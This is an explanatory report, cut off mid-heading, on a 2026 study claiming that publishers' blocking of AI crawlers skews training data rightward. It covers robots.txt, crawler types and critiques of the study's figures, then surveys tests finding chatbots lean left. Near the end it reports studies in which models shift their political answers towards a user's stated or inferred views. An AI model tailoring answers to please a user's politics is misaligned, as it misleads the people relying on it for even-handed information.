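# The 2026 Report of Ideological Skew in AI Training Data: Its Claims, Its Critics and the Evidence

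## How web text becomes training data, and how websites can refuse

In February 2026 PSG Consulting, a US political consultancy, and its sister organisation, Innovating for the Public Good, announced that the largest single source of training data for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, leans towards conservative and factually unreliable material. Their press release, *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026), summarised a survey of which news and political sites allow access to the programs that gather web text for AI. The researchers did not examine any training dataset. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) analysed several such datasets and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every one.

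Text from a newspaper's website goes through several steps before it can affect a chatbot's answer, and somebody can drop it at most of those steps. Much of the dispute is about which steps matter.

### From a news page to a model

AI companies collect web text with crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages automatically, usually by following links. Search engines have relied on crawlers since the 1990s, and AI companies now run their own. Many model builders also take pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive of the web anyone can download for free. Its crawler, CCBot, runs a new crawl about once a month, and the August 2026 crawl collected 2.14 billion pages by Common Crawl's count. The archive covers only part of the web. CCBot gives priority to sites near the centre of the web's network of links, so it is more likely to crawl a newspaper thoroughly if hundreds of other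 sites link to it than if few do. Common Crawl stores the server's full response, including the page code, and keeps the plain text in a separate file.

Before the archived article can enter a training dataset, dataset builders filter the raw crawl, discarding much of it, including spam, navigation menus and repeated text. They sort pages by language and remove duplicates, so a wire story that forty newspapers ran may survive in a single copy. They also score pages for quality, using simple rules or a small classifier, and drop those below a threshold. Google built its C4 dataset this way in 2019 from one Common Crawl snapshot, and the AI company Hugging Face published a more refined procedure, FineWeb, in 2024. The choice of threshold bears directly on the February claim, since a site that admits every crawler can still lose most of its pages at this stage.

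If the article passes, it joins a pre-training dataset. Few developers publish theirs, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, does. Ceron and colleagues examined its Olmo 3 model stage by stage. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a dataset named Dolma 3, compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to improve later predictions. This took 90% of the computation used to train the base model. The other 10% was spent repeating this process on Dolmino 3, a smaller and more strictly filtered collection.

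The resulting model can continue a text but is poor at conversation, so developers use post-training to turn it into a chatbot. Olmo 3's developers trained it on example dialogues and then on preference data, which push the model towards the kind of answer that a judge preferred and away from the alternative. The dialogues come to 3 gigabytes and the preference data to 810 megabytes, against 4.05 terabytes for Dolma 3. The school-funding article is therefore part of a body of text about a thousand times the size of the material that teaches the model how to reply. But the smaller material comes last, and a developer can write it with political questions in mind, so a tilt in the web text need not reach the chatbot's users unchanged.

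### How much of the data comes from the web

Open datasets differ in how they use web text. RefinedWeb, used to train the Falcon models of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, consists of processed Common Crawl pages. Ceron and colleagues describe Dolma 3, from 2025, as a broad collection of web-scraped documents that is less filtered than Dolmino 3. The Pile, an older collection from the research group EleutherAI, combines filtered Common Crawl text with other sources.

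Common Crawl says its archive supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A figure of 60% also circulates, because OpenAI drew on the archive less heavily during training than its size would imply. PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good complain that the major developers have since given only general descriptions of their data, so outsiders cannot state the web's share for current commercial models.

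News is a modest part of the web text used for training. The Reuters Institute, a centre for journalism research at Oxford, cites a 2023 analysis of C4, a dataset of web text, in which "News and Media" made up 13% of tokens. That category included Wikipedia, Scribd and Goodreads as well as newspapers. C4 is old and later datasets may differ, but the figure is a reason not to treat news sites' openness to AI crawlers as representative of the whole web.

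### Asking crawlers to stay away

The newspaper can object before any of this begins. Its usual means is robots.txt, a plain text file on the site in which the owner lists what each crawler may fetch. The convention dates from 1994, when owners mostly wanted to spare their servers, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version in 2022. Four lines bar GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and admit everyone else:

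```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

The user agent is the name a crawler uses to identify itself. The slash means every page on the site, and the asterisk means every crawler the file does not name. GPTBot follows the two lines under its own name and ignores the others. The last two lines change nothing, since crawlers may treat access as allowed unless a rule forbids it. A survey of robots.txt files would therefore count a site as open to GPTBot whether its owner wants the crawler there or has never heard of it.

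The file can't enforce its own rules, so each crawler's operator decides whether to comply. The owner also has to know each crawler's name and add new ones as they appear. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that in October 2026 the four companies backed a draft standard that lets the owner refuse AI training by every participating company at once, by writing `__usage_ai-training` where a crawler's name would go. Microsoft will honour the signal from 1 February 2027, and Google plans to do so early that year. OpenAI says in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that it aims to do so in "the coming months" and that its existing controls remain in force. Anthropic says that it began recognising the signal on 30 October, although a rule that names its own crawler takes precedence. Surveys that count only rules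 against named crawlers will miss sites that switch to the new signal.

### Refusing at the server

With active blocking, a website tries to enforce its refusal instead of relying on the crawler's operator to respect it. The site's server, or a service such as Cloudflare that receives requests first, checks each request and sends suspected crawlers an error message, a puzzle meant for humans or fake pages. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes detection methods ranging from matching the crawler's announced name or network address to browser fingerprinting, which looks for technical traits that distinguish automated software from an ordinary visitor's browser.

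A site's robots.txt file and its active blocking can conflict. OpenAI advises owners whose pages its crawlers cannot reach to check both, because a protection service may block a crawler that robots.txt allows. Anyone can read a robots.txt file, but to detect active blocking a researcher has to request pages under a crawler's name and see what comes back. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined robots.txt files and tested for active blocking.

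A paywall blocks both people and machines unless they have paid or logged in. Google says its crawlers cannot enter paywalled pages without the publisher's permission, which a publisher may grant so that people can find the articles through search. A paywall does not include any rule about AI, so a newspaper may charge readers without barring any AI crawler, or bar every AI crawler while letting people read for free.

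Publishers have other ways to refuse, which surveys seldom count. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, refers to thirteen recommended techniques, including plain-language rights statements. Some are rarely used. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues checked the 10,000 most popular web domains for a "noai" tag, which marks a page as off limits for AI training, and found it on 17.

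### What each crawler collects

An owner who bars "AI crawlers" may be refusing quite different things. Some crawlers gather pages for training, long before any user sees a result. Others fetch a page while a user waits, and the chatbot draws on it to write one answer without any change to the underlying model. Several companies also run crawlers that build a search index, from which a chatbot later picks the pages it needs. Six names come up constantly in the debate:

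| Name in robots.txt | Operator | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Gathers training data |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Gathers training data |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | Gathers pages for a public archive that many developers train on |
| Google-Extended | Google | Fetches nothing; it is a permission setting |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Fetches pages live at a user's request |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity, an AI search company | Builds a search index |

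Google checks the Google-Extended rule to learn whether it may use a site's pages for its Gemini models. Lists of crawlers often include Google-Extended, but no program of that name visits websites; Google fetches pages with its ordinary crawlers. An owner can therefore refuse AI training and stay in Google Search. Active blocking cannot achieve this, because no requests come from Google-Extended, and blocking Googlebot, the search crawler, would put the site's place in search results at risk.

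Common Crawl warns that a rule blocking its crawler, CCBot, withholds the site from everyone who uses the archive, including those who build search indexes. A rule against ClaudeBot is narrower. Anthropic treats it as a request to leave the site's future material out of training, and runs separate crawlers, Claude-User for live visits and Claude-SearchBot for search.

Unlike all of these, ChatGPT-User is triggered by a person, so OpenAI says that robots.txt rules may not apply to it. Perplexity says that it doesn't build foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which others build products) and so uses nothing PerplexityBot collects for pre-training. A newspaper that blocks only these two mainly makes itself harder for chatbots to look up, and does little to change what future models learn. A survey that averages over all AI crawlers mixes the effects of blocking on chatbot lookups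 and on training.

These descriptions come from the companies, and a site owner has no way to check them. Liu and colleagues also point out that a page fetched live for one user could enter a training dataset indirectly if the company later trains on its users' conversations.

### Who rates the outlets

Testing whether conservative or unreliable sites are more open than others requires a label for every site. The February survey took its labels from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), which many academic studies also use. MBFC's staff assess outlets by hand under a standard method. According to Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, an outlet receives a category, such as left-center, least biased or right-center, a rating for factual reporting that can run from very low to very high, and a rating for overall credibility. MBFC judges lean and accuracy separately, so a left-center and a right-center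 newspaper can both score high on facts. Sites that often promote false or misleading stories, cite poor sources and disclose little about their editing tend to be classed as "questionable source" or "conspiracy-pseudoscience".

The main criticism of such ratings is that they rest on human judgement, so a rater's political slant may affect the labels. The risk is greater when a study compares outlets' political lean with their reliability, because the same organisation rates both. If its staff were too quick to doubt conservative outlets, they would rate those outlets as less factual regardless of how accurate their reporting was.

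Careful raters disagree about the politics of a text. Ceron and colleagues had two annotators use written guidelines to judge whether 200 documents from Olmo 3's training data supported or opposed various policies. Their agreement averaged 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It reached 0.89 on environmental protection but only 0.48 on restrictive financial policy. Those ratings were for single documents, while a rating for a whole outlet has to sum up thousands of them and applies to everything the outlet publishes. In a count of conservative material by source, a right-leaning paper's weather report therefore counts as much as its editorials.

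## The February 2026 report: its claims, numbers and method

Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm in Washington, studied which of 153 US news and political outlets blocked which of 27 AI crawlers. Its report, *AI Large Language Model Training: The Potential Risks of Ideological Skewing*, compares the results using MBFC's ratings of the outlets' political lean and factual reporting. The sponsors, PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good, announced the main figures in a press release on 24 February 2026. The release doesn't list the outlets or crawlers, give group sizes or define "accessible", the word on which its best-known figures depend. Calculations from the published numbers narrow down what they could mean, but don't settle it.

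### Who made it

Page Gardner founded both sponsors. PSG Consulting sells strategic services to campaigns, advocacy groups and nonprofits. According to the Women's Media Center, which lists Gardner as an expert for journalists, she spent more than twenty years in senior roles on national, state and local campaigns. She then founded the Voter Participation Center and the Center for Voter Information, which work to register and turn out unmarried women, people of color and millennials. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, describes her as a left-of-center activist and says she worked on Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign. Michael Whouley, one of Dewey Square's founders, was that campaign's field director.

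The second sponsor, Innovating for the Public Good, is a nonprofit that describes itself as a research and development incubator for democracy. It raises money through ActBlue, the donation platform used by Democratic candidates and progressive groups. Its appeal there is openly partisan. The group promises programs to "defeat autocracy, halt the increasing dominance of minority rule" and accuses "the Right" of having worked for decades to create a country with fewer rights and opportunities.

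A group with those aims has an interest in finding that AI systems learn from too much conservative material. That is a good reason to want the underlying data, but it doesn't justify dismissing the counts, because robots.txt files are public and anyone can repeat the exercise. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025), published four months earlier, reported a similar pattern in a different sample, where 58% of politically neutral outlets disallowed OpenAI's crawler, compared with 4.1% of right-leaning ones. The sponsors therefore overstate the novelty of their research when they call it "first-of-its-kind", but the earlier result makes their main finding more credible.

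### The case for a skew

The sponsors, PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good, begin by saying that people increasingly come across facts, narratives and moral claims through language models. They call these models "unseen editors of the public sphere" and see political bias and factual error in them as a problem for democracy as well as a product defect.

A company that gathers open-web data can use only the pages it can reach, and each publisher decides whether to allow access. Dewey Square found that blocking was strongly related to both an outlet's politics and its accuracy. Center-left outlets and outlets with high factual ratings block the most, while conservative, far-right and low-factuality outlets block far less. The sponsors conclude that the remaining text is more conservative and less reliable than it would be if every publisher had made the same choice. This can happen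 without anyone intending it, as when a newspaper blocks crawlers to protect its business and an AI company respects that decision.

Tim Chambers, a principal at Dewey Square, calls the pattern a "clear inverted funnel", in which exposure to crawlers falls as factual reliability rises.

One reply is that AI companies can license text they are not allowed to crawl. The report's researchers counted about a dozen major public licensing agreements, worth a total of hundreds of millions of dollars and covering more than 50 publications across the political spectrum. The sponsors say these deals do not remove the imbalance, because conservative and far-right text often reaches developers through both crawling and licensing, while a center-left outlet that blocks crawlers must rely on licensing. That argument is about how many ways each side's text can reach developers, not how much of it does.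 The conservative Media Research Center sees the opposite imbalance in the licensing market, saying in NewsBusters' *MRC Warns Trump Admin* that AI platforms sign contracts with left-leaning outlets over ten times more often than with right-leaning ones.

Another reply is that developers can correct a tilt after pre-training. The sponsors concede that fine-tuning and alignment work, both forms of post-training, "may partially offset" the asymmetries, but say the companies disclose too little for outsiders to tell whether they do.

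The best defence of the report's method is that developers keep their training data secret. Researchers who can't open a commercial training dataset have to work with what is visible from outside, and crawler permissions are among the few visible things that plausibly affect what goes in. Developers who think the resulting picture is wrong could publish figures that correct it. But secrecy only explains why the researchers used permissions as a substitute for content, not how accurate that substitute is, which may vary between datasets.

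The sponsors also list risks unrelated to crawlers. The contractors who rate a model's answers may bring in the biases of their own demographic groups. A small network of investors and executives has great influence over capital, media and AI companies, while regulation lags behind. The sponsors also accuse companies of "bothsides-ism", arguing that those which train models to be politically even-handed may end up treating false claims as respectable. Gardner concludes, "We either regulate these powerful AI tools or we let them regulate us."

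### The figures

The 153 outlets and 27 crawlers form 4,131 pairs, and the question for each pair is whether the outlet allows the crawler access. The press release gives figures for only some groups of outlets.

| Outlets | Accessible to AI crawlers | Explicit blocks | Median outlet's blocking of the seven "highest-impact" crawlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center-left | Under 40% | About 32% | 100% |
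| Conservative | Not given | About 4% (implied) | 0% |
| Far-right | Nearly 80% | About 3% (implied) | 0% |
| "High" factual rating | Under 50% | Not given | Not given |
| "Very low" factual rating | About 90% | Not given | Not given |

PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good say that center-left sites explicitly block specific crawlers in about 32% of "interactions", roughly eight times the conservative rate and nearly ten times the far-right rate. Those ratios imply rates of about 4% for conservative sites and slightly more than 3% for far-right sites. "Interactions" presumably means outlet-crawler pairs. If so, the average center-left outlet explicitly blocks between eight and nine of the 27 crawlers, compared with about one for the average conservative or far-right outlet.

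The medians are the most striking numbers in the table and the easiest to misread. A group's median is the share of the seven crawlers blocked by its middle outlet when the outlets are ranked by that share. Suppose that each group has 21 outlets, and that every outlet blocks either all seven crawlers or none. If eleven center-left outlets and ten conservative outlets block them, the medians would be 100% and 0%, although the groups differ by only one outlet.

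The explicit-block rates show that the real difference is much wider than that. If conservative outlets name an average of only 1.1 crawlers each in their blocking rules, at most about 15% of them can name all seven of the highest-impact ones, because each outlet that does so adds seven to the group's total. Any others that block all seven must use another method, such as a rule against every crawler. At least half of the center-left outlets block all seven by some means. The medians therefore make a large gap look total and hide the exceptions. Among the 50 biggest news sites studied in Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post blocked every AI crawler in the analysis, while Politico and Fox News admitted all of them.

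The press release also leaves out the criteria for labelling the seven crawlers "highest-impact". The criteria matter because a list that included live-lookup agents would be less relevant to the sponsors' thesis than a list of only training crawlers.

The press release gives no figures for the non-partisan outlets in the sample or for any outlets to the left of center-left. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* covers both groups and finds that restrictions were strongest among neutral outlets and declined towards either end of the spectrum, with far-left sites also more open than moderate ones. If the same is true of Dewey Square's 153 outlets, the contrast is between mainstream and fringe publishers at least as much as between left and right, and the release reports only the half of the pattern that supports its headline.

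The results on accuracy and on politics may also overlap. If many of the sites with a "very low" factual rating are far-right, their openness is counted twice, once as a finding about reliability and once as a finding about ideology. The researchers would have to separate the two by comparing outlets with the same factual rating but different leanings, or the same leaning but different ratings. The press release contains no such comparison.

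### What "accessible" might count

Explicit blocks account for only part of the reported lack of access. Center-left outlets are less than 40% accessible, so more than 60% is closed to crawlers, while explicit blocks make up about 32%. If both percentages refer to the same pairs, explicit blocks account for roughly half of the closure and something else accounts for the rest. If so, the unexplained share is larger for far-right outlets, where slightly more than 20% is closed and explicit blocks account for only about 3 percentage points.

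Deliberate rules against particular AI crawlers better explain the difference between the groups. Accessibility differs by about 40 percentage points between far-right and center-left outlets, and explicit blocking differs by about 29, so on the same assumption these rules would produce nearly three quarters of the gap. That supports the sponsors' view that the pattern results from publishers' choices, although their headline percentages must also reflect other things.

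Blanket rules may explain the remainder. A newspaper can admit Google's and Microsoft's search crawlers by name and use the asterisk line in robots.txt to bar all others, which refuses most or all AI crawlers without naming any of them. That refusal would show up in a count of accessibility but not in a count of explicit blocks. It is as much a refusal as a rule that names AI crawlers, though whoever wrote it may have been thinking of crawlers in general.

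Partial rules would change the meaning of the figures more. News sites routinely close a few directories to all crawlers, such as internal search results and login pages, but leave their articles open. A researcher could score such a site as accessible, inaccessible or something in between. If Dewey Square gave half credit for partial access, an outlet could lose half its accessibility score even though all its articles were open to crawlers. The unexplained 17 points for far-right outlets would then mean that about 34% of their pairs involved a partial rule, and the 28 points for center-left outlets would mean about 56%.

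The study may have used a scale of this kind. Jessica J. González, co-chief executive of the media advocacy group Free Press, writes in Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI* that sites in the study could block crawlers, "partially block" them or give them full access. She doesn't explain how the researchers scored the middle group.

Dewey Square's team may also have tested for active blocking by requesting pages under each crawler's name instead of reading robots.txt files. If so, its figures might include refusals by protection services that an outlet's staff had never configured, along with paywalled pages and ordinary faults such as time-outs.

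Blanket rules and server refusals would strengthen the sponsors' argument, because they keep articles away from crawlers. If the rules are only partial, much of the measured inaccessibility would involve pages that no dataset builder wants, which would weaken the argument.

### How much 153 outlets can tell

The number of pairs makes the survey look larger than it is. An outlet's owner usually sets an AI policy and applies it to several crawlers at once, so 27 observations of one newspaper may reflect a single decision. Newspaper chains often use one policy for many titles, which further reduces the number of independent decisions.

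The margin of error depends heavily on whether each outlet's decisions about different crawlers are independent. Twenty hypothetical center-left outlets with an average accessibility of 40% would make 540 outlet-crawler pairs. If those pairs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 points either way. If each outlet admitted either every crawler or none, the survey would have only 20 independent observations for that group, and the margin would be about 21 points. The difference between those outlets and 20 far-right outlets at 80% would then be 40 points, plus or minus about 28.

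The true group sizes may be larger or smaller, and real outlets fall between the two extremes. On these assumptions, a difference of 40 points is still unlikely to be chance. The data give little support to much finer comparisons, such as the one between conservative outlets at 4% and far-right outlets at 3%. Margins of error also depend on roughly random selection, and the sponsors' release includes no explanation of how the researchers picked the 153 outlets. If the list had mostly national newspapers on one side and small opinion sites on the other, the gap in blocking would reflect size and business model as much as politics.

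### From permission to training data

The headline claim is that the largest single source of training data "is structurally skewed". Dewey Square measured permission to collect text, and several things lie between permission and the contents of a dataset. For any two groups of outlets, the relation is roughly this:

center-left text ÷ far-right text = (ratio of text published) × (ratio of accessibility) × (ratio of text kept after filtering)

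The survey is relevant to the middle term, which is one half when accessibility is 40% for center-left outlets and 80% for far-right ones. Blocking would therefore halve the ratio of center-left to far-right text.

Whether the dataset then leans right also depends on how much each group of outlets publishes and how the text is filtered. If center-left outlets publish ten times as much as far-right outlets and filters treat both alike, the dataset still holds five times as much center-left text. With the same filtering, it would hold more far-right text only if center-left outlets published less than twice as much as far-right outlets. Filtering could shift the ratio in either direction. If it favoured polished reporting over low-quality sites, it would offset some of the effect of blocking.

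"Skewed" can therefore mean that blocking has moved the mixture to the right of where it would otherwise have been, or that conservative material outweighs liberal material. Dewey Square's figures give some support to the first meaning but can't establish the second. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in open datasets, which contradicts the second meaning but is compatible with the first. Much of the apparent conflict between the February claim and its critics comes from treating a claim about how the mixture changed as a claim about its overall balance.

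The factor of one half is only a guide. It counts every outlet equally, while a dataset gives more weight to outlets that publish more. If the largest center-left publishers block more than smaller ones do, the loss of center-left text would be greater than the outlet average implies. Press Gazette lists the BBC, the New York Times and AP News among the publishers that block every crawler in its analysis. The list also includes the Daily Mail and the Telegraph, so weighting by size would also show a good deal of conservative text being lost. The average also covers 27 crawlers, although a dataset builder who relies on Common Crawl needs only CCBot to have access.

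Direct evidence would come from counting what the datasets contain, which *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* does. It found that as moderate outlets tightened their restrictions, their presence in training datasets declined relative to hyperpartisan material. This supports the first meaning of "skewed" better than anything in the February press release does. But the decline is relative, so moderate sources could still be the larger group.

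The phrase "largest single source" is also an exaggeration, since it refers to the open web as a whole, and news is a modest part of that. News may well matter more for political questions than its share of the text suggests, but the sponsors would have to show that separately.

### From training data to answers

Even an accurate inventory of the training data would not show what a chatbot tells its users. The sponsors' concession about fine-tuning matters because their warnings about public discourse concern those answers. They are right that outsiders can't inspect most companies' corrections, but outsiders can put political questions to the finished chatbot and examine its replies, which reflect both the data and the tuning. Dewey Square's study did not include such a test, so it offers no evidence about the direction or size of any bias that reaches users.

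Klonick and DiResta (2026) observe in *Invisible Source Skew* that crawler restrictions also affect the pages chatbots look up live, but they focus more on companies' choices about sources than on publishers' permissions. Reddit had licensed its content to OpenAI, yet its share of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers fell by 86% in August 2026, from an average of 3.83% to 0.52%, with most of the drop occurring within a week. Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain why, but no one has shown that a change in Reddit's permissions explains the fall.

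That episode concerns citations, so it is no evidence about pre-training. It does illustrate how loosely access and use can be connected.

### How others retold it

The report attracted little independent commentary, and what there was tended to restate its claim more strongly. The sponsors had already done this to some extent. The report's title refers to "potential risks", and the body of the press release describes a skew in the part of the open web that is available for training, but the release's opening sentence applies the skew to the training data itself.

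González went further in March 2026, writing in Pressing Issues that language models "are disproportionately trained on biased, low-fact and right-leaning sources". The report's finding was about who may collect text, and nothing in the published figures establishes her claim about what models have learned from. She represented the report's breadth more faithfully, noting that it lists over a dozen kinds of bias in training data, including the dominance of English, a preference for the Western canon and the over-representation of well-resourced publishers. The last of these is in tension with the headline, since many of the newspapers that block crawlers are well-resourced.

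BriefGlance's unsigned article *AI's Hidden Bias* (2026) likewise says AI systems are "being trained on a diet of information" with a conservative and unreliable slant. It adds that a model's output will "inevitably" reflect and amplify bias in the data. The sponsors had conceded that tuning might partly offset the imbalance, but the article presents this possibility as something AI companies claim and cannot prove.

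González also described using Google's Gemini to try to understand a friend's cancer diagnosis. It gave her conflicting statements, and the top answers cited websites she had never heard of instead of leading cancer research institutes. She thought the report helped explain why. But Dewey Square had surveyed 153 news and political outlets, and the sources shown beside an AI answer usually come from a live search, so those outlets' crawler rules are unlikely to explain poor medical links.

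## The opposing views: chatbots lean left, and blocking matters little

Researchers who put political questions to chatbots usually get answers that lean left. American conservatives conclude that AI has a political problem, but the opposite of the one PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good described in February 2026. AI companies have made an independent argument about the cause, saying that publishers' blocks remove too little text to change a model.

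### The conservative case

Former officials of the first Trump administration founded the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a pro-Trump think tank, in 2021. In *An America First Federal AI Framework*, its analysts Mahmood and Burtell credit the president with "historic leadership" on AI. They also published the institute's argument about bias on 16 March 2026.

Burtell and Mahmood (2026), in *AI Transparency*, say that technology companies have already used their position to control information, for instance by banning Donald Trump from social media. Chatbots extend that power because people rely on them for research and advice and can't see the choices that shape the answers. Anyone could spot the error when Google's image generator drew the Founding Fathers as black women in 2024, but a slanted answer about tax policy can pass unnoticed because it doesn't contradict such a plain fact.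 Fox News' *Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics* quotes Burtell as saying, "AI is persuasive, and it also leans left."

Burtell and Mahmood agree that training data matter, and they expect web text such as Wikipedia to push models left. They also blame system prompts (the hidden instructions that a developer adds to each conversation) and the contractors who rate answers in post-training. Their evidence that executives tilt models on purpose is thin, because it consists of an online exchange that reads more like a joke than a plan. In it, the investor Paul Graham suggested biasing ChatGPT towards "better policies" and OpenAI's Sam Altman thanked him for the "feature request".

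AFPI ran no tests of its own, although Burtell told Fox News about "what we found". Its main statistic, that 23 of 24 models leaned left across eleven questionnaires, comes from earlier work by the researcher David Rozado. AFPI also states that right-leaning outlets receive less than 1% of the news citations in AI answers, but this is not evidence about training data.

### What the tests found

Rozado also ran the most varied of the tests, for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative, free-market think tank in New York. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combines four methods and covers 20 conversational models and six base models, which have had pre-training but no post-training.

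- Rozado compared the models' wording with speeches in Congress, using 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats favour ("gun violence") and 1,000 that Republicans favour ("southern border").
- Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini labelled them left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
- GPT-4o mini also scored how favourably each model wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists.
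- Each model took three political questionnaires, ten times each.

The conversational models scored left of centre on average by every method. Base models also leaned left, but much less, except on the questionnaires, where they scored near the centre.

The wording method has the strongest evidence behind it. When Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets, the results correlated at 0.80 with the bias ratings of AllSides, a US company that rates media. But Rozado admits that the phrases Democrats use may be more common in everyday speech. In the other three methods, an OpenAI model labelled or sorted the answers, and Rozado ranks OpenAI's GPT-4o among the four most left-leaning models. If the grading model is itself biased, it could misplace the centre in either direction.

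Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University had people grade the answers instead. Grimmer and Hall are also fellows of the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning think tank at Stanford. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that the three researchers put 30 questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans then rated the slant of the answers. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. The raters saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's.

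In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later run with models released by late summer 2025. Raters found every major model except Gemini noticeably left-leaning, and even Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five. Hall discloses paid advisory work, unrelated to the research, for Meta and the investment firm a16z crypto.

The Washington Post modelled its June 2026 test on this research. Jeff Bezos owns the newspaper and founded Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, one of the developers tested. According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the Post queried six models directly, without any information about a user, and limited each answer to 30 words. It then recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The percentages below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean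 left on political questions* and Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026).

| Model | Only left-leaning | Both sides | Only right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | Not given | Not given |
| Gab Arya | 50% | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

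Arya's result is surprising because Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises it as built on conservative principles. The Post must have asked about 30 questions, since GPT-5.5's one exclusively right-leaning answer made up about 3% of its total. With that many questions, Claude and Grok differ by one left-leaning answer, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini differ by 22. Gemini usually presented both sides, even though 30-word answers leave little room for a second.

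The tests agree much more on the leftward lean than on which companies' models lean furthest. Rozado ranked Grok as the second least left-leaning and two versions of Gemini as the most left-leaning. By late summer 2025, Hall's raters had put Grok furthest left and Gemini closest to neutral. They had seen DeepSeek's models as neutral in the earlier run, but a year later the Post classed 70% of DeepSeek's answers as exclusively left-leaning. Developers replace their models every few months and the tests use different methods, so a company's place in one ranking doesn't reliably predict its place in the next.

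### How much the questions shape the answers

Many earlier studies relied on the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave the test to ten models without requiring them to choose an answer. Four models never picked an option, and the other six failed to pick one for about a quarter of the propositions or more. The researchers read 100 of these non-answers and found that 63 argued both sides. Forcing a model to choose may therefore produce the opinion that the test records.

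Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may be caused by this format. Tam gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, 84 unfinished sentences such as "Abortion access in America should be", and judged every answer from its chat version to be balanced. This suggestion fits the questionnaires better than the newer tests, because the Post, the Stanford and Dartmouth researchers, and Rozado (in three of four methods) let models answer in their own words and still found a left lean.

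Small changes in wording can also change a result substantially. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 either to "state" its opinion on each proposition or to say how it "perceives" the proposition. Its position on the political compass shifted by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020, though it stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant.

Users' political vocabulary has a similar effect. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, wrote pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Switching terms reversed the model's position in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for three closed models. When the researchers told a model that the user was liberal or conservative, its answers moved towards the user's side. Depending on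 the model, the answers given to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale.

All six models tested in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) scored left by default. The paper suggests that part of each score may come from the model accommodating the kind of person who would ask such questions. If so, a conservative user may see less of the lean than the published scores imply.

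These objections are stronger against single answers and exact scores than against the overall finding of a left lean. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight models the compass test in 300 set-ups, varying the language, instructions and order of options. The scores varied considerably, but most models still leaned left on average. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, added questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic poll, and phrased each request in 30 ways. They found that the compass test exaggerated the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5, but models with post-training generally leaned left on both the compass test and the survey questions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports the same pattern when models vote on parliamentary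 motions, with rewording changing some votes but not the broad lean.

Agreement between questionnaires, free text and human raters is better evidence of a left lean than the number of studies that find one. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) treats that number as convincing, but all twelve compass studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed tested some version of GPT-3.5, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

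None of these tests can separate the effects of pre-training from those of post-training. Researchers could compare a base model with its chat version, but Debevc and colleagues warn that random answers on the compass test also average out at the centre. The near-centrist scores of Rozado's base models may therefore reflect incoherent answers, as Rozado acknowledges.

### What would count as neutral

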